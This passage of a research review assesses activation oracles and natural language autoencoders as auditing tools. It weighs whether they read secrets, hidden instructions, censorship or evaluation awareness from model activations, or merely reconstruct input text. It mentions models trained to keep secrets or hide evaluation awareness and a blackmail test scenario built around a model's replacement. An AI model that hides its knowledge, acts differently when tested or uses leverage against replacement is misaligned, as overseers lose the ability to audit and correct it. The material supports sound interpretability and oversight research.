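Anyone who read the text could answer those questions too. It is much harder to show that a learned reader conveys information that isn't in the text, and most of the disagreement about activation oracles is about this.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues started with six sets of questions that earlier papers had used to show that readers work. Each question pairs a subject with an object, such as the United States with the dollar. The target model processes a passage that refers to the subject, and the reader has to name the object.

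Li and colleagues tested two readers built on Llama 3.1 8B. One was a copy fine-tuned with Pan and colleagues' method, which receives the activations of every token at one layer. The other was Patchscopes, which receives only the last token's activation. They inserted that activation at each of the reader's 32 layers in turn and counted the item as correct if any of the 32 answers was right. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the passage and the question, with no activations. An answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens of the output.

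| Question | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral 8B in every role, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test with the jobs in sequence instead of spread across GPUs, the Patchscopes average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

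Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the text-only model, which is true on average, but the trained Llama reader did significantly better on both athlete questions. Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, since the trained reader answers briefly and an ordinary chat model can reach the 20-token limit before it answers the question.

Despite the tie at 0.64, the trained reader could only have learned the subject from the activations, because it never saw the passage. But these questions cannot show whether it also read the currency from the target's activations or read only the words "New Zealand" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, because the reader and the target were copies of one model and had the same knowledge.

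Li and colleagues found that a reader from another model family did far worse. Ministral, trained to read Llama's activations, scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six tasks. Given activations from a passage about paella, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. Its own knowledge did not help because it had not identified the dish. Li and colleagues say that inadequate training may explain the low scores.

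### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A reader can answer from the input text only if the activations preserve enough of it. Li and colleagues checked this by training a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct each passage from its layer 15 activations. They then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question, but not the activations.

When the reconstructing model had the activations of every token, it recovered the passages almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Llama's answers from the rebuilt text averaged 0.64, the same as the trained reader's answers and Llama's answers from the original text.

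One activation preserves much less. The phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the kind of event but loses the place. The best BLEU score was about 13. Even so, answers based on the best of these reconstructions beat Patchscopes on three of the six tasks, but Patchscopes did clearly better on the other three.

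Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each item and its scores were averaged over 15 source layers, so Li and colleagues also compared the methods at layer 15 with one insertion. They write that reconstruction always does better under these conditions, but in their own results the trained reader did better on the athlete questions at that layer, scoring 0.68 and 0.83 against 0.58 and 0.76 for reconstruction.

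This experiment shows that text inversion could explain the readers' scores. It doesn't show that the readers work that way, because Li and colleagues trained the reconstructing model to recover text, while the reader had a different objective. There is more reason to suspect activation oracles of inverting text, since 60% of their training examples ask for neighbouring text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues measured how well an oracle could recover neighbouring text inside a model's written reasoning. The oracle recovered words it had not been given, scoring 0.38 for the text that followed and 0.45 for the text that came before, on a 0-to-1 score for matching tokens (F1). A language model that saw only the captured tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20.

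### Facts that only the target has learned

To rule out shared memory, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on facts the reader could not know. They invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person for the fine-tuning. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions.

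In the original version, the attributes fit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and follows cricket. In the shuffled version, he keeps his name but gets someone else's attributes, such as France, asado and skiing. In the fantasy version, both names and attributes are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

At test time, the target processed only the sentence "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the reader had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of". The trained Llama reader's scores are below, next to those of a text-only model that had learned none of the facts.

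| Attribute | Text only, fitting | Reader, fitting | Reader, shuffled | Reader, fantasy | Reader, shuffled target, scored on fitting attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
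| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The reader scored 0.72 for country on fictional people, double the text-only score. That score alone does not establish success, because the names themselves are clues. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes, the score fell to 0.03.

The last column explains the fall. Li and colleagues scored the reader's answers about the target trained on shuffled facts against the original, fitting attributes. Country accuracy was 0.94. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France, but the reader guessed Pakistan from his name. Averaged over the six attributes, the reader matched the fitting answers 40% of the time when the target had learned something else, and 33% when the target had learned them. Training the target on the fitting facts therefore did not visibly help the reader.

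A no-activation baseline can mislead unless it attempts an answer as often as the reader does. With Ministral, the trained reader scored 1.00 on country and the text-only model scored 0.03. The text-only model scored low mostly because it refused to answer or wrote more than 20 tokens of conversational preamble. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes, the reader's score fell from 1.00 to 0.01.

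Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board game. Guessing could account for some of this, since Patchscopes gets 32 attempts per question and there are few popular sports. To estimate the effect of guessing, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times with different random seeds and without any activations. It scored 0.19 on both sport and board game.

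In a related test, Li and colleagues kept the target's activations the same and changed the reader. An ordinary Llama, used as the Patchscopes reader, got 2% to 3% of the shuffled attributes right. A reader that had learned the shuffled facts got 19% to 35% right, depending on the layer.

### What a zero on the invented attributes shows

The fantasy scores look like the cleanest result, because the target had learned the facts and the reader, which had no way to guess them, got none right. When Li and colleagues tested the target's recall of the facts, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music genres. The researchers suggest that readers may be limited to their own world knowledge.

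This inference holds only if the facts were in the activations that the reader received, and the target's ability to recall them doesn't establish that. Li and colleagues tested recall with prompts that an attribute would complete, such as the person's name followed by "is from". The reader received activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't prompt for a country or a food. The target may retrieve such facts only when they help predict the next word.

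Another experiment by Li and colleagues hints that this happens. They gave a target trained on the shuffled facts a list of one person's attributes, ending with "Their name is", and used Patchscopes to ask for the name. A reader that had not learned the shuffled facts produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, but only from the last layers, and it never produced a full name. Li and colleagues think the partial matches occurred because the target was about to write the first name. When they removed the words "Their name is", the method stopped working.

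Vocabulary is another possible cause of the zero score in the fantasy case. A reader that was never trained on the word "Veloria" may be unable to produce it, even when the activation identifies the country.

Li and colleagues addressed both problems in a follow-up. They made a fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten labels per attribute, and trained the target on all 200 people. They trained the reader on the facts about 160 people, so that its training data included the labels, and tested it on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the same split, using the last token's activation at layer 15.

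| Attribute | Target's own recall | Probe | Trained reader | Trained reader, target never taught the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With ten equally common labels, guessing would be right 10% of the time, or for 4 of the 40 people. The probe scored 0.18 for country, or 7 people, and guessing would do at least that well about 10% of the time. It scored 0.20 for music and for board games, or 8 people each, which guessing would reach about 4% of the time. Guessing would reach the 0.30 for drink less than 0.1% of the time, and the same is true of the 0.38 for food. We can learn little from the country score in any case, because the target itself could recall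 only a fifth of the countries.

So the probe did better than chance overall if chance is 10%, but the right figure may be higher. If there were fewer than ten labels, or some were much more common than others, a probe could score well by always naming the most common one. Randomly assigning ten labels to 200 people would give the most common label to only about 13% of them, but attributes that a language model invents can be far less evenly distributed.

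If the labels were evenly spread, the activations held some of the facts, since an invented name gives no hint of an arbitrarily assigned food. In that case, the trained reader could read the target once it knew the words, since it averaged 24% against the probe's 25% on people it had learned nothing about, and much of the original zero came from its not knowing the words. If a few labels dominated, both tools may have been naming common labels, and we have no evidence that the activations contained the facts.

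Neither case supports a general claim that readers cannot extract information that only the target has. The probe's low scores also don't establish that the facts were mostly missing from the activations, because the probe had about 16 examples per label to fit weights for 4,096 numbers. Li and colleagues also stopped the fitting after five iterations.

Giving the reader activations from an ordinary Llama and asking it about the same 40 people would help settle this. Neither model would know the facts, so the score would be the reader's guessing rate. The shuffled dataset avoids the vocabulary problem because France and skiing are ordinary words. The reader tends to answer "Pakistan" on that dataset, which is the paper's strongest evidence that readers substitute their own knowledge. But a reader might fall back on the name because it finds nothing else in the vector.

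### Facts that only the reader knows

The last column of the table above comes from the reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained the reader on the fantasy facts and left the target as an ordinary Llama, which had no information about what Gravos Brixuna liked to eat. They argue that a reader that reported only the target's knowledge would score zero.

The trained reader scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Expecting a score of zero is slightly too strict, because a reader that always picks the same one of ten labels would be right about 10% of the time by chance, and Patchscopes again had many attempts. The trained reader's 0.45 on food is still well above 10%. It evidently took the name from the activations and supplied the food from information stored in its own weights.

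This is a more serious problem for auditing than the zero score in the fantasy experiment, because a zero at least shows that the tool isn't working. In the reverse experiment, the reader gave specific, factually correct answers that described knowledge the target did not have. The trained reader averaged 27% accuracy, compared with 24% when the target did know the facts. The two runs used different people, so the three-point difference means little, but accuracy clearly does not show which model the facts came from.

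### Removing answers that the text gives away

Li and colleagues test the reader on facts with known answers. An auditor more often wants to know about the target's current reasoning, for which no one has constructed a known answer. Jakkli and colleagues looked at points where Qwen3-32B stops and reconsiders while working through arithmetic. In one example it writes "So the final result should be −4006" and then "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The oracle received activations from a few tokens around such a point and had to say what was missing, what the model was unsure about or what alternatives it was considering.

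They collected 2,300 such points from 2,000 solutions, choosing ones where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. A language model judge rated 230 of the oracle's answers correct and specific.

They then gave the preceding text, without activations, to another language model and discarded every case where that model could answer the question. About 100 remained, just over 4% of the total. So someone with only the transcript could have worked out the answer in more than half of the oracle's apparent successes.

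The filter discards cases where the text reveals the reason for a hesitation, even though the oracle may have read that reason from the target's internal state. Surviving the filter also doesn't show that an answer came from the activations. The oracle could make a lucky guess that the text-only model did not make, especially since there are a limited number of ways to go wrong in arithmetic. With 2,300 points and several questions at each, 100 lucky guesses are possible. To estimate their number, one could score each answer against a different, randomly chosen hesitation and count how many the judge still accepts. A stricter check keeps the captured tokens identical while changing the reasoning that led up to them.

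Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether a language model could answer the questions from text alone. It answered 0 of 181 correctly when it saw only the captured tokens, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. In a separate multiple-choice test with four possible reasons for the hesitation, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model given the same tokens as text. That favours the oracle, but the test had only 15 questions, so the gap is three answers.

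Text inversion doesn't help the reader when the answer isn't in the text yet. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target arithmetic problems, made it answer without any written reasoning, and asked the oracle which number was coming. For problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle said "the number 10" every time. A large model forced to answer immediately may not have worked out −8369 before it starts writing, so this could be another case of missing information. But it can certainly work out 1+1, and the oracle failed on that too. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they did not test this thoroughly.

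### Running the oracle with nothing to read

Some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects or give false answers about them, although they have learned the facts. Jakkli and colleagues hoped an oracle could reveal what such a model was withholding. They asked Qwen3 about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps in Xinjiang, then asked the oracle three questions about each response. They repeated the questions with no activations inserted, and gave the plain transcript to an ordinary copy of Qwen. The table shows how many of the three answers indicated censorship.

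| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Xinjiang | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers with activations and seven of nine without. Nine answers are far too few to conclude that activations make the oracle worse, but they do show that an answer such as "yes, the model is hiding something" is no evidence about the activations here, since the oracle also gives that answer without them.

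The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it learned about these subjects in its own training, and some questions name the subject ("is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?"). Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracle training also loosens the restrictions that stop Qwen from discussing these subjects. Without the empty run, an auditor might have concluded that the oracle had extracted concealed facts.

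The oracle made at least some use of the activations. It distinguished sensitive conversations from banal ones every time, though it could have done this just by recognising the topic of the text. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks on which text inversion cannot help.

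A run without activations tests only whether the reader uses them. The reader in Li and colleagues' reverse experiment would presumably have passed, because without activations it would not have known whose favourite food to name. Yet it reported nothing about the target's knowledge. Detecting that error requires a target that has not learned the facts or has learned different ones.

### Secrets that are absent from the text

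The best evidence for oracles comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested them on models with secrets acquired through fine-tuning. They used three kinds of secret-keeping model built by Cywiński and colleagues, and compared the oracle's results with those that group had published for other tools. Those tools included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate features.

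The Taboo models are 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads internals. Text inversion cannot explain this, because the word isn't in the text, and an oracle guessing from the English vocabulary would almost never name a secret word such as "moon".

A second group of Gemma models had learned to treat the user as male or as female and to deny knowing which. The prompt was "What gender do you have on file for me?" The oracle got 97% right from the full prompt and 99.5% from its last ten tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

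The third task used Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to follow a hidden instruction in its prompt. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. The instruction was written in the prompt in base64, a public encoding that any computer can reverse, although Karvonen and colleagues say that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone. An oracle could in principle rebuild the encoded string from the activations and decode it without learning anything about how the target interpreted it. This is probably hard to do, but the task doesn't rule it out.

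Methods that use only the model's text did well on these tasks too. The best of them had the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle equalled or beat the best such method on two of the three tasks.

These averages also depend on how often a reader names one model's hidden word when it is reading a different model. The oracle could score 21% overall by finding every hidden word about a fifth of the time, or by always finding about four easy words out of twenty. If it names common words regardless of the target, some of its hits are accidental. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* measured this for another reader, a natural language autoencoder that describes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. For every hidden word, the paper counts how often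 the descriptions of each model mention it.

Such false alarms were rare, except for "book" and "song". For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding some other word. The paper concludes that these false alarms explain why its reader seemed so much better on the models that were hiding "book" or "song". At that 40% rate, a mention of "book" is weak evidence. If there were 20 equally likely secrets and the reader always mentioned "book" when that was the secret, then by Bayes' rule a mention would raise the probability that the secret is "book" from 5% to only about 12%.

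### How readable is a fine-tuned secret?

Even a real success on narrowly fine-tuned models may not carry over to ordinary ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues argue that training a model on one narrow subject leaves an easily readable mark on its activations. They find it by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The mark is often strongest in the first few tokens, whatever the text is about. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning works much like adding a constant vector to the model's activations, and found that oracles are good at detecting an added vector.

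Karvonen and colleagues knew of this problem. The fine-tuning data for the Taboo and gender models was 90% general chat, which should weaken the mark left by fine-tuning. For a fourth test, they trained models to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage dangerous sports, with 50% chat in the data. They took the differences between each model's activations and the original model's on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and asked the oracle to describe them. An automated auditor based on GPT-5 used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the model had learned.

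Subtracting one model's activations from the other's controls well for text inversion, because both models process the same request. The auditor averaged about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. Most of the models behaved well on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

The method that Minder and colleagues had designed to read fine-tuning marks also scored about 2 out of 5 on these models. That suggests the mark could still be read when half the training data was ordinary chat. It is less clear whether 90% ordinary chat is enough to hide it. A joke about a barista has nothing to do with investments, so the oracle most likely detected a permanent feature of the fine-tuned model. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know what somebody trained into a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the oracle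 could report what a model is processing at a given moment.

A constant mark can reveal one secret word or one gender per model, but it can't reveal that Maria Silva likes one food and Ahmed Hassan another, because it is the same for both. The shuffled biographies are therefore a better test. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

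Chance should be near the untrained models' score. Many attributes belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so naming one such attribute every time would be right 3% to 5% of the time. Some attributes are more common, and oracle training teaches a model to give short, definite answers, which could raise its score even if it ignored the activations. Applying the same trained oracle to a target that had never seen the biographies would show how much of the 14% comes from better guessing.

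Karvonen and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, with "yes" correct half the time. A preference for popular sports helped much less on these questions, and the trained oracles still clearly beat both Patchscopes and oracles trained only on questions about system prompts. For Llama and Qwen, they even beat the fine-tuned targets, which were close to chance on these questions. This is the best sign so far that an oracle can get a specific, arbitrary fact out of a target when neither the text nor the oracle's own memory could supply it. Oracles do this much less often than the Taboo and gender results suggest.

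## Tests that change the model's internal state and watch the answer

A fine-tuned fact stays in the target's weights whatever the model is doing, but auditors usually want to know about temporary states, such as whether the model represents a question as incomplete or a prompt as a possible test. To check whether a reader can report such states, researchers can run the target twice with different earlier text and capture activations at identical words in both runs. The reader's answer should change between runs if it reads the target's state, but will stay the same if it only reconstructs those words.

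If the answer stays the same, the reader did not use the difference between the runs, but it did not necessarily miss relevant information. The two sets of vectors almost always differ because activations depend on all the earlier tokens, but they may not differ in a way that matters to the question. Researchers need a positive control to check this, such as a probe that can distinguish the runs using the same vectors. If the answer changes, the reader used information beyond the captured words, but it may have done so by recovering earlier words, which also leave traces in the vectors.

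### Identical words after different questions

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, each with a complete and an incomplete version. One complete puzzle describes a swimming pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, and its incomplete version gives only the floor area. Qwen3-32B worked through both versions, and its reasoning on the incomplete ones was clearly confused. The researchers chose 54 neutral fragments of reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. In one condition, they copied the exact words from the complete run into the incomplete one.

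| Puzzle | Words at the capture point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The two percentages correspond to 32 and 31 fragments, so in the one case that differed, the oracle wrongly reported a gap in the complete puzzle and none in the incomplete one. It never correctly named what was missing.

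The two incomplete conditions use the same puzzle and the same preceding reasoning, so the extra 21 points in the 78% result came with the model's own words at the capture point. Even if the 78% is taken at face value, a report of missing information is weak evidence, because 59% of complete puzzles also produce one. If the chance that information was missing had been put at 50%, such a report would raise it to only about 57%.

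Jakkli and colleagues ran no positive control to check whether the vectors for "No, because it's a" encode that a dimension is missing. The target model may have represented this at earlier tokens, while processing the puzzle, and may retrieve it through attention only when it needs the number. The result therefore doesn't show whether the oracle made an error or the vectors lacked the information.

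Bauer and colleagues adapted the puzzles for AObench, their set of tests for oracles, and concede that these items "may be impossible for AOs to pull out". In their version, the target lacks a piece of information and doesn't detect that it is missing, so nothing would cause its activations to record the gap.

AObench also includes a more general test, in which the oracle receives activations for the same tokens from different contexts and has to give meaningfully different answers. Bauer and colleagues report that their retrained oracle did significantly better on it than the original. This suggests that some of the original's insensitivity was due to the oracle itself and not to missing information, although the new oracle also received activations from five layers instead of one, and the added layers may have supplied information the original lacked. An oracle could also pass by making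 up a different answer for each context. When Bauer and colleagues included this test in a reward for further training, the oracle improved on some of their evaluations and got worse on others.

### Changing the reason for a second thought

Jakkli and colleagues applied the same idea to the hesitations in Qwen3-32B's reasoning, about 100 of which remained after their filter for text inversion. They took cases where the oracle had correctly named the reason for a hesitation, introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, and kept the captured tokens the same. Many edits failed because the model no longer hesitated or hesitated for an unrelated reason. In the 15 cases they report, the oracle switched to the new reason in 8, kept its old answer in 5 and switched to a wrong reason in 2.

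In all eight correct cases, the oracle restated a keyword from just before the captured tokens. In one example, the model checks that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original run, it uses the identity *(a − b)(a + b) = a² − b²*, and the oracle, reading only the captured tokens ". Wait,", answers that the model is exploring algebraic identities. In the edited run, the model checks the last digit instead and writes that this covers only the units digit. The oracle, reading the same tokens, answers that the model is uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit".

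The oracle extracted something from the activations here, since ". Wait," contains nothing about digits. But it could have extracted either the preceding sentence or the target's reason for hesitating. This example can't distinguish the two, because a model that has just checked one digit would naturally doubt the others. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter the edited runs for text inversion. A sharper test would make the edit earlier and leave several unchanged sentences between it and the captured tokens.

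The seven failures also had no positive control. The researchers know the new reason because the model later wrote it, but the reason may not have been present yet at ". Wait,". A reasoning model may write "Wait" out of habit and only then find something to check.

The reason may also be spread over more tokens than the oracle received. On the earlier, similar task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle explained hesitations better with more tokens. With twenty tokens, it roughly matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with fifty it did better. Longer windows also give an oracle more text to reconstruct, but the ordinary model already had all of it, so reconstruction alone doesn't easily explain the advantage. The oracle's training may have taught it to answer in a way the judge preferred. In one run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the oracle's objective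 but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

### Answers that the target is about to give

The earlier arithmetic test, in which the oracle kept predicting 10, also changes the state and keeps the text fixed. Jakkli and colleagues ran it once with activations from the whole prompt and once with activations from only the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same for every problem. When they asked the oracle what the model was planning to answer, it gave 12 for the problems with answers −8369 and 909, and 123456789 for the problem with answer 2408.

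For such problems, nobody showed that the answer was in the activations. The target writes a long number in several pieces, so it needs only the first piece before it starts. The sum 1+1, on which the oracle also failed, is closer to a positive control, because if the target is about to write 2, its last layer must favour "2" at the last token before the answer. However, the oracle read activations from halfway up, and nobody checked that layer with a probe or the logit lens. With the whole prompt available, an oracle could in principle have reconstructed an easy sum and solved it itself. Its fixed answers therefore look like a default of the oracle, but they don't show whether the target had computed −8369.

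The sycophancy test used Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral disputes. Jakkli and colleagues selected about 200 prompts on which a stated user preference reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B, and compared ten prompts that included the preference with ten that didn't. With the preference included, the model's reasoning supported B without mentioning the user. According to the summary of their post, the oracle detected the influenced answers with an AUC of about 0.55, slightly below the 0.60 it reached with the whole assistant turn. It was also poor at predicting from the tokens just before the response whether the answer would be A or B, with an AUC of 0.55.

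If each prompt supplied one response, these scores are very imprecise. With ten cases of each kind, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both chance and the probe's 0.77.

The probe can't serve as the missing positive control, because the researchers scored it only on its own training data. It may also have detected which answer the model was arguing for rather than the user's influence, since every influenced response ended in B and every other response ended in A. Ruling this out would require cases where the model chooses B without any hint. The oracle's low score could therefore reflect either its own failure or a lack of information about the user's influence.

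Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoid part of this problem. They give Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option as a hint. The square marks the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If the model picks the marked option on the last question but answers correctly without the square, the hint influenced it. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the hint did not. A judge then reads an NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimates whether the hint had an effect. Because the model answers wrongly in both groups, the judge can't tell them apart just by knowing that the answer is wrong.

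Scores on this test improved during the first 100 steps of NLA training and then levelled off. Giving the NLA more layers and earlier token positions didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than a transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. But all their NLAs trained on much the same objective, so they could all miss the same information. A probe trained on the same activations and tested on new questions would help to show whether the information is there.

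### States that researchers add themselves

Researchers can also make sure that the information is there by adding it. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the model still replied in an ordinary tone and a language model that read the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At 0.5, the model talked like a pirate. At 1, it wrote only strings of fours and the oracle returned nothing.

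This is the clearest success in these experiments, because the reply contained nothing about the sea from which the oracle could have inferred the concept. But it covers only one concept, and the post doesn't report what the oracle answered at a strength of 0, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The concept also suits the oracle's training, which included Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions such as "talk like a pirate". A vector that researchers add on purpose may be much easier to find than a gap the model has detected in a puzzle, so we can't infer much from this success about how well the oracle would find such a gap.

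Bazzani and Mossing did a broader version with an NLA. They made steering vectors for 58 concepts, added them at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while it processed 48 web documents, and had a judge check whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned the concept. They left out the vector for xylophones because it didn't make the model talk about xylophones. This check is useful because a vector that doesn't change the model's behaviour may not represent what researchers think it does.

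The NLA mentioned the concepts more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, even though it had trained on layer 24. A researcher who looked only at layer 24 could therefore miss a concept that was present a few layers earlier. Bazzani and Mossing also found that the NLA kept getting better at naming the added concepts through most of its training. The target and the vectors didn't change, so the earlier misses must have been the NLA's errors.

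### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore set up conditions that should raise or lower this belief in Claude Opus 4.6 and checked whether an NLA's descriptions changed in the expected direction. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and used an automated grader to find references to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time.

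Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first compared evaluations with real use. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

With 50 transcripts, the 95% interval for the noise floor runs from about 1% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation doesn't clearly exceed it. In the two false alarms, the descriptions may have correctly said that the conversation was about evaluations, and the grader counted this as a belief about being in one.

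The second manipulation was steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested, then either added this difference to every layer or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it on all six evaluations they tried, including two sets of exam-style questions where the model never mentioned a test. But they changed every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described the vector they put there, as the oracle did with the pirate vector.

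Such a vector may or may not also change what the model believes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered open models along directions that probes use to detect evaluation awareness. As expected, the models then voiced more of it, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. A judge's average score rose by up to about 0.7 for Olmo3-7B Think but only 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

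For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just synthesised a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but argues that none of the three manipulations shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Some of the flagged descriptions fit this explanation, such as one about thinking through a "GPQA-style question", which names a well-known science benchmark,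 but a description of an "Indian chemistry exam format" did not count as awareness. In both cases, the model may have recognised the style of a question without drawing conclusions about its own situation.

### Why the right direction does not give the right amount

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure and the model's belief are "directionally related". A measured rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test in 20% of transcripts or that it puts the chance of a test at 20%.

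Suppose the measured rate of test awareness falls from 20% to 9% after a realism edit, and the NLA falsely reports awareness in 4% of the transcripts where there is none. If the NLA detects 90% of the real cases, awareness fell from about 18% to 6%. If it detects only 30%, awareness fell from about 60% to 20%. The measured drop is the same in both cases and correctly shows a decrease, but in the second case awareness was present in most of the original tests.

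The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, the grader would flag about 10% of transcripts with 10 tokens sampled from each, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flag a transcript if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, a rule they call arbitrary. It can still be used to compare conditions if the sampling stays the same.

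The blackmail evaluation shows how much the measure can miss. In this scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The NLA's descriptions mentioned awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model's own responses did. Random sampling explains part of the gap, because the model's remark about a test took up few of the thousands of tokens in a response. If the remark takes up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens misses it about 60% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the remark didn't mention awareness.

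This is close to a positive control, because the model had written down its suspicion, but nobody checked whether the neighbouring activations also contained that suspicion. The result still means that a low NLA rate on the other evaluations can't establish that the model thought they were real use.

### A label for each prompt

To measure how often a reader misses the target's awareness of being tested, researchers need to know which individual prompts the target recognised as tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to label each response with this information. It trains Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning.

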